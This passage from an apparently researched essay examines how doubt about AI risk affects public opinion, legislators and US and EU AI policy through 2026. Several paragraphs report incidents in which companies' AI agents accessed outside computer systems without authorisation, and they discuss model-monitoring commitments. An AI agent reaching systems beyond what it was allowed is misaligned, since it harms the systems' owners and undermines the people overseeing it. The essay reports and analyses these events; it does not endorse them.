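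If the same is true of AI, Chan and colleagues had little to lose by moving the wide intervals for their key ratio from a note at the end of their paper to its summary. But most people accept that migration can be counted, even if imprecisely. The probability of extinction is a more doubtful kind of number, and a range such as "1% to 20%" could make an estimate of it look more scientific than it is. Nobody has shown how readers would respond to such a range.

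In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler studied the effect of quoting one expert from each side. All participants saw how many experts on a panel favoured each position, and some also read conflicting comments from two of the experts. Even with the full count in front of them, those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. On the issues with a strong consensus, they were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

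Perceived disagreement can then reduce support for a policy. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen varied what Americans heard about how much scientists agree, and found that even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy. Together with Koehler's result, this suggests that a company could weaken support for a rule just by getting a dissenter quoted beside each worried scientist, without persuading anyone that the science is wrong.

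This may work less well for AI. Many people probably already assume that AI experts disagree, so one more dissenter would tell them little. Some may also treat disagreement about a possible catastrophe as a reason for caution, which would be consistent with the local officials' answers. A hearing with one witness on each side would fairly represent the split among Field's experts over whether catastrophic risks are overstated (43% agreed), but it would exaggerate their division over whether technical researchers should be concerned about such risks (77% agreed).

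Researchers could test this with Field's two figures. They could show one group of people the 77% figure, a second the 43% figure, a third both and a control group neither, and then ask everyone how risky AI is, how much they trust AI researchers and whether they support a specific rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 65%, they would need about 1,400 people in each group, or 5,600 in all, which is just over half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

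### Legislators' attention and votes

Legislators may respond differently from the public, because they have staff, party leaders and lobbyists to advise them. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions, which contained a story, expert information or only background about the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), their later account of the experiment, gives the false arrest of Robert Williams, caused by facial recognition, as an example of a story.

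Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in each office clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021. Compared with the background emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had responded to the background emails, about 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to stories. With roughly 2,400 offices in each group, a gap of 0.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance, which fits their conclusion that stories and expert information worked equally well. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about competition.

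A researcher therefore cannot count on technical evidence to win a legislator's attention over someone with a good anecdote. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more likely to engage, so whoever reaches them first may have an unusual opportunity. But Schiff and Schiff's experiment compared stories with facts, so it doesn't show whether legislators respond differently to confident and doubtful claims. They also ran it a year before ChatGPT's release, when legislators had heard much less about AI.

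Getting a legislator's attention does not always win their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that policy stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. A story that persuades a legislator's office to open an email about AI safety could likewise make the legislator less willing to vote for a bill.

*Is technology governance changing* (2024) found that public discussion influenced American policymakers' attention to AI only when that discussion was about economics. If this is still true, a campaign could make many voters worry about losing control of AI without getting the subject onto a legislative committee's agenda.

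No published experiment seems to have measured how doubt about AI risk affects legislators' votes. The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer with an experiment on ordinary bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random, so he could compare the positions of legislators he had briefed on a bill with those of legislators he had not. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) also examined how legislators learn from colleagues' cues and group discussion, which a study of a single briefing would miss.

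A caucus could use a similar method for a bill on AI risk. One group of legislators might hear Lofgren's claim that there is little scientific evidence of harm, and another might hear that there is too little research to tell. Researchers could then record how each group voted.

Such a test would need more legislators than Zelizer had. He could combine results from many bills, but a legislature may consider only one major bill on AI risk in a session. With 75 legislators divided into two groups, researchers could reliably detect only a difference in support of at least about 30 percentage points, so they would have to repeat the experiment in several states. They could instead compare states without an experiment, as *Salience, Scientific Uncertainty, and the Agenda-Setting Power* does for HPV vaccination and indoor tanning. It uses perceived scientific uncertainty to help explain how many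 bills legislators introduce. For AI, researchers would have to separate the effect of doubt from that of lobbying, because legislators in states where companies spend heavily on lobbying may also be the ones who hear most often that the evidence is weak.

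## What policy followed, and what changed when new evidence arrived

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single message, but officials and legislators hear many arguments before they decide. Recent decisions on AI show how much weight people publicly gave to scientific uncertainty, and how much to competition with China, the cost of rules, or the difficulty of complying with fifty sets of state laws. The summer of 2026 also provided a rough test of whether new evidence changes anyone's position.

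### The decision to monitor open models

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its findings in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting these models or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor them but not restrict them "at this time".

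The evidence was too weak to favour either policy, so NTIA needed other reasons for its choice. Its main reason was that a ban on publishing weights would stop outside researchers from studying the models and producing the evidence the government lacked. NTIA also warned that investment might move abroad and that foreign developers might publish similar models anyway. Some commenters thought the constitutional right to free speech protected the publication of weights. Rivalry with other countries was an argument both for and against restrictions, which might keep rivals from building on American models but might also help them by slowing American research.

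NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and restrict models if the evidence justified it. It was willing to have the government require audits and disclosure where appropriate. This plan is much easier to defend than waiting without gathering evidence.

The plan depended on open models trailing the best closed ones. NTIA expected that officials could test the closed models to learn what open models would later be able to do, and prepare before the open ones caught up. Suppose open models trail by a year, and the government needs eighteen months to test a model, agree on a response and put a rule into force. The weights will have been public for six months when the rule takes effect, and nobody can recall them. If a developer publishes a leading model's weights straight away, officials get no warning. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence might appear only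 after companies had built or released the dangerous models, and that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

Doubt was the stated reason for this decision, which was only a recommendation. Lofgren cited the recommendation the following month when she argued against SB 1047. When Trump returned to office, he revoked Biden's order, and the monitoring plan no longer had the support of the president who had asked for it. In March 2026, twenty months after the report, the White House was still asking Congress to ensure that national security agencies had enough technical capacity to understand frontier models. An official who recommends monitoring faces few consequences if a successor does not fund it.

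### The fight over state laws

Doubt about the risks played a much smaller part in the dispute over federal pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters said a patchwork of state and local laws was holding back the industry and its ability to compete with China, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

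Uncertainty about AI's dangers was a weak argument for a ten-year freeze on state regulation. Supporters of the freeze could have said that the dangers were too poorly understood to regulate, but someone who does not know what AI will do in five years has little reason to stop states from responding to it for ten.

Opponents mostly talked about harms that voters already recognised. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republicans who broke with their party said the moratorium would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. According to Inside Privacy, legislators from all 50 states, 40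 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected.

The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Senators were more divided than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had promoted the idea, had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. When the deal collapsed, Cruz also voted to remove the provision. A second attempt to pass a moratorium, in that year's defence authorisation bill, also failed after objections from both parties (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

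Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. He argued that the country was in a race with adversaries, that fifty sets of rules burdened companies, that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and that some were regulating beyond their borders. He also wrote that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution", which he gave as a reason to hurry rather than wait for evidence.

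In March 2026, Trump's advisers turned the order into advice for Congress in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. They would have let states keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers, which covered much of what senators had defended in 2025. But they wanted to stop states from regulating AI development, as California does in SB 53.

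The administration got some results without a new law. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate to oppose a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In the quoted passages of the letter, the White House called the bill "unfixable" but did not say that the risks were unproven. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and the AI company xAI sued but before any court ruled. Connecticut's governor, however, signed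 a broad AI law over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group.

Arguments about the cost of AI laws can be as uncertain as arguments about the danger of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a forecast of how much state laws would slow adoption and how much that would reduce tax revenue. Researchers can test this forecast by comparing states, but only if Congress doesn't override their laws first.

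In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a shorter freeze in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of such a freeze. The trends that Chan and colleagues used give some idea of what he meant. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete would grow about 35-fold in three years if it doubled every seven months, and about 4,000-fold if it doubled every three months. Either trend could stop, and the ability to complete longer tasks is not the same as greater danger. But a legislator who thinks the future of AI is too uncertain to regulate should also hesitate to forbid others from regulating it for a fixed period.

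### Weaker rules in New York and later ones in Europe

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December, about a week after Trump's order. The final law dropped that rule and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million, but it kept the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York's law ended up close to California's, with process rules but no ban on releasing dangerous models.

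The two states' laws fit the view that weak evidence justifies disclosure before it justifies prohibition. They also fit a simpler explanation, that companies fight hardest against the provisions that could cost them most. The text of the laws cannot show which explanation is right, since both predict it. Trump's order does not seem to have deterred New York from regulating, although Hochul might have signed a stricter law without it.

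In the European Union, the uncertainty was about how companies should comply with the AI Act, which places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for meeting them. The EU therefore amended the law in 2026 and postponed the duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

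People could support this delay and still accept that a biased hiring system can do harm. The uncertainty was about what a company must do to obey the law, which resembles Lofgren's complaint that developers had no standard tests to pass. The European delay is easier to defend than an open-ended call for more research because public bodies can remove the uncertainty by finishing their work, and the law sets a date on which the duties begin. But companies help write the standards, so those that want more time can gain from slow committees, though drafting standards for a new field takes a long time anyway. European companies and governments also complained about cost and competitiveness, and would have welcomed a delay even if the standards had been ready.

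### Who changed position in 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. The incidents showed that behaviour seen in controlled tests can also affect the outside world, which had been one of the doubts about advanced AI. They were weaker evidence about biological weapons or extinction. People who had objected that loss of control was purely hypothetical now had a reason to reconsider, and the dated statements below show who did.

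| Who | Before the incidents | Afterwards | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | In September, asked Congress for mandatory rules | Position on binding rules |
| The White House | In February, opposed a Utah bill that required incident reports | In October, considered requiring incident reports itself | Argument, and part of its position |
| Lori Trahan | In June, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws | In November, proposed letting stricter state laws stand | Position, after an election as well as the incidents |
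| David Sacks | In 2025, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering | In August, warned that a regulator would delay new models | Neither |
| CCIA | In May, warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" | In December, asked for one harmonised national approach | Neither |

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The proposal includes testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-release evaluations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The evaluations could become a substantive rule if failing one blocked a model's release. OpenAI also backed four California bills. It said that it had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for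 mandatory national AI safety rules*.

OpenAI credited its change of mind more to better models and the prospect of AI speeding up its own development than to its agents' behaviour. That explanation is also more flattering to a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The statement committed OpenAI to less than the headlines suggested. It named no federal bill, and OpenAI wanted the duties to fall on a small group of frontier companies. Governor Newsom signed two of the four California bills on the day OpenAI announced its support. One of them, SB 813, provides for the state to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks but does not itself oblige developers to hire them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out.

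OpenAI's earlier record also complicates the comparison. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to senators that a new agency license the most capable models. A comparison that starts in 2024 shows a skeptic of regulation changing its position in response to events, but including 2023 makes the change look like a return to an old position. Anthropic is an even less useful test case because it had supported SB 53 before the incidents.

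On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) signed a voluntary one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models in training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing" and "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), which notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. OpenAI had said three weeks earlier that AI-accelerated development demanded "more than voluntary commitments", but signing the accord was consistent with its call for mandatory rules.

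Unlike SB 53, the accord calls for outside audits. However, California can fine a company that breaks SB 53, while the White House can only criticize one that breaks the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 administration officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. Outsiders can check whether the companies keep these promises. The White House also said that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". This does not rule out a slower or narrower threat, but someone repeating the statement could easily leave out "immediate and widespread".

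The administration's language changed more than its policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on October 4. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton said that people wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that developers were responsible for what their agents did. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was considering making incident reporting mandatory. A year earlier, Trump had justified his AI policy almost entirely by the need to win a race.

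The administration had called Utah's reporting bill unfixable eight months before it considered mandatory reports, but its objection was to a state law. Trump's order of December 2025 had already told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state ones. The incidents may have made a federal reporting requirement more urgent without changing anyone's view of who should impose it. Clayton also said that the government should not hold companies back.

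Not all the policy changes began with the incidents. In June, a month before the first disclosures, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as a step in the other direction, toward lighter regulation. On that reading, White House policy softened after the evidence of danger grew.

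Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, opened an investigation of leading AI companies for possible deception and risks to consumers. He also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that would protect them from competitors, much as Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing. These positions are consistent, since a company may be careless with its own models and also want rules that hurt its rivals.

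Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23. It would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she also wanted to expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

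By then Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. Her changes suggest that both the election and the break-in by an AI agent mattered. A new majority makes it easier to let stricter state laws stand, which the break-in did not particularly require, while more incident reporting is an obvious response to incidents. This is only an inference from the text of her proposal, and a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56.

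People who kept their positions had usually based them on something the incidents did not affect. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, still wanted companies to face one set of rules in all 50 states, as he told a panel on December 1. An AI agent breaking into a computer system is not a reason to prefer 50 sets of rules to one. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers, Fiefia and a privacy advocate all agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it. Fiefia had not changed his position either, and planned to propose his Utah bill again.

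### Whether more evidence settles the dispute

In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that these controversies usually begin with conflicting values and interests, and that more research often prolongs them. Science is varied enough that each side can find sound and relevant facts to support its position, which he called an "excess of objectivity". For example, a geneticist who studies how a genetically modified crop works and an ecologist who studies its effects on a field may both be right about the crop, and further research gives both of them more evidence to cite. Sarewitz concluded that people should argue about their values openly and settle their disagreements through politics, after which science can help them reach the goals they have chosen.

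The response to the incidents partly supports Sarewitz's argument. Disagreements continued over state and federal power and over whether companies can police themselves. But evidence had more effect than his argument implies on the narrower issue of incident reporting, where OpenAI, Clayton and Trahan all moved in the same direction within three months. Reporting may be easier to agree on because it serves people with different values, including those who think the danger is exaggerated and can expect the reports to show it.

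This is an imperfect test of his claim, because the incidents were events rather than research. When a company admits that its agents entered someone else's system, a rival expert has little room to deny it. Laboratory studies are much easier to dispute, and most of the evidence on advanced AI risk is still of that kind.

New evidence can also leave most people's votes unchanged even if everyone accepts it. The rule from the earlier examples was worth having if the probability of a danger was above 37.5%. Suppose the incidents were four times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not. A legislator who had put the probability at 20% should now put it at 50% and switch to supporting the rule. A colleague who started at 5% should move to about 17% and still vote against it, and one who started at 60% should move to about 86% and still vote for it. All three accepted the same evidence,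 but an observer who saw only the votes would think two of them had ignored it.

People who disagree about the rule's downsides, or about how bad a mistake would be, also disagree about how much danger would justify it. They can therefore keep disagreeing about the rule even as their estimates of the danger rise together. This is close to Sarewitz's point.

### Effects on researchers

Political doubt may also change what scientists study and how they describe it. In *Seepage* (2015), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argued that climate scientists had adopted some of their critics' framing. Their main example was the "pause" in global warming. Critics said warming had stopped after 1998, and scientists then wrote many papers about the slowdown, often calling it a "pause", even though they did not think long-term warming had ended. The slowdown was also not unusual in the temperature record.

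The paper suggested three psychological reasons. Scientists who are often called alarmists may understate their findings to avoid fitting the description. They may also overestimate how many people share their critics' opinions, and assume that propaganda affects only other people. Some researchers would answer that short-term changes in temperature are worth studying no matter who mentions them first. This objection is fair and makes the effect difficult to prove, since a scientist responding to a good question may write the same paper as one giving in to pressure.

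Evidence of this in AI research is thin. Opponents of regulation often use the term "marginal risk", and NTIA based its analysis on it, but here a critic adopted a term researchers were already using, rather than the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues used it in a research paper in February 2024, and Casado gave it a narrower meaning that December. Better evidence would be safety researchers adopting Casado's meaning, which counts only new kinds of harm as marginal risks. Scott Wiener did something similar when he insisted that SB 1047 was not about existential risk, but he was a legislator trying to pass a bill. Researchers whose funders worry about catastrophe may feel the opposite pressure, to describe an ambiguous result as a warning.

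The federal government may have begun a larger experiment of this kind. On September 29 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as far as the law allows. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than humans, and much of the argument about extinction is over whether anyone will build it. The term can now mean an ordinary chatbot in a federal document. If a scientist uses the official wording in a grant application, readers will find it harder to tell which meaning she intends. It will also be harder to count how often officials discuss the more speculative danger, because the same words will appear in documents about government websites.

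### Why delay is hard to attribute to doubt

NTIA's decision is the most likely case of doubt delaying policy, because the agency gave the lack of evidence as its reason. But the fear of driving research abroad and the possible conflict with free speech supported the same recommendation. Attributing the delay to doubt would require knowing what NTIA would have advised if the evidence of danger had been stronger and the other objections unchanged.

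In the pre-emption dispute, the White House helped to stop Utah's bill with arguments that hardly mentioned the science, so opponents can block a rule without appealing to doubt. Doubt does not reliably stop rules either, since California, New York and Connecticut all passed AI laws while experts still disagreed about the risks. Before passing theirs, legislators in California and New York dropped the provisions that would have needed the strongest evidence. These few cases suggest that doubt weakens rules more often than it prevents them, but the threat of lawsuits or expensive campaigns may lead legislators to make the same concessions.

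The events of 2026 came too close together to tell their effects apart. Within about six months, AI systems improved sharply, AI agents caused incidents, two large companies prepared to sell shares, and voters gave control of Congress to the other party. Every company and legislator saw all of this, so there is no comparison group that missed the incidents.

People's stated reasons would be more informative if given in advance. Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 that policymakers agree beforehand on which discoveries would justify which rules. If officials who wanted to wait had written such a list then, their response to the incidents of 2026 would have shown whether a lack of evidence was really what held them back.
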